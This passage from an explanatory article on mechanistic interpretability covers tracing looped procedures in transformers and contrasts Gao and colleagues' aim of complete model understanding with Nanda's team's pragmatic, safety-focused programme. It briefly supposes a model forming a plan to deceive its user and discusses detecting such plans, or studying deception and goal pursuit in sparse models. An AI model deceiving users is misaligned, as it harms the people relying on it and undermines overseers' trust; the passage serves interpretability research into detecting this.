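A formula with 30 levels of nesting would take 30 passes, but the same rule describes each pass, so the explanation doesn't get longer with the procedure. Similarly, one description of an iteration head covers every written step in a chain of thought. But a loop doesn't have to write its intermediate results in words, so researchers would need to know how the model stores them.

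These constructions show that a transformer can carry out a long procedure with a short description, but not that training would find it. A model trained in a loop could develop a different method, or use its passes for different purposes on different inputs. Like models compiled with Tracr, constructed models can lack many of the complications of trained ones, so success on them is only a minimum requirement for a tracing method.

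### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers also disagree about whether tracing a whole model is the right goal. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues said they eventually hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They think completely understanding a model about as capable as GPT-3 would greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition. The same kinds of circuit may recur in sparse and dense models of different sizes. If so, researchers would know what to look for in a frontier model even if they couldn't trace all of it.

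In a comment on that proposal, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals and principles. Those circuits would presumably have many more parts than the two neurons and two attention channels that close a string.

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out a more pragmatic programme that gives up complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and judges interpretability by whether it helps with specific, measurable safety problems. For a long procedure, researchers might try to detect one important intermediate result, such as a plan to deceive the user, without explaining how the model reached it. This could be useful much sooner than a complete trace, and researchers could compare it with simpler methods, such as reading the chain of thought.

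One programme aims for a complete explanation, because a partial one can't rule out dangerous behaviour if an unexamined combination of neurons could change what a model does. Nanda doubts that researchers could ever guarantee that an explanation is complete, so the other programme aims to measure how well a partial one works in practice.

Gao and colleagues also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or the pursuit of goals. This would require less computation than explaining a frontier model on all its training data and might support an argument that the frontier model is safe to use, but it would not explain how that model behaves in other situations. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a complete trace could be too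 long for anyone to understand.
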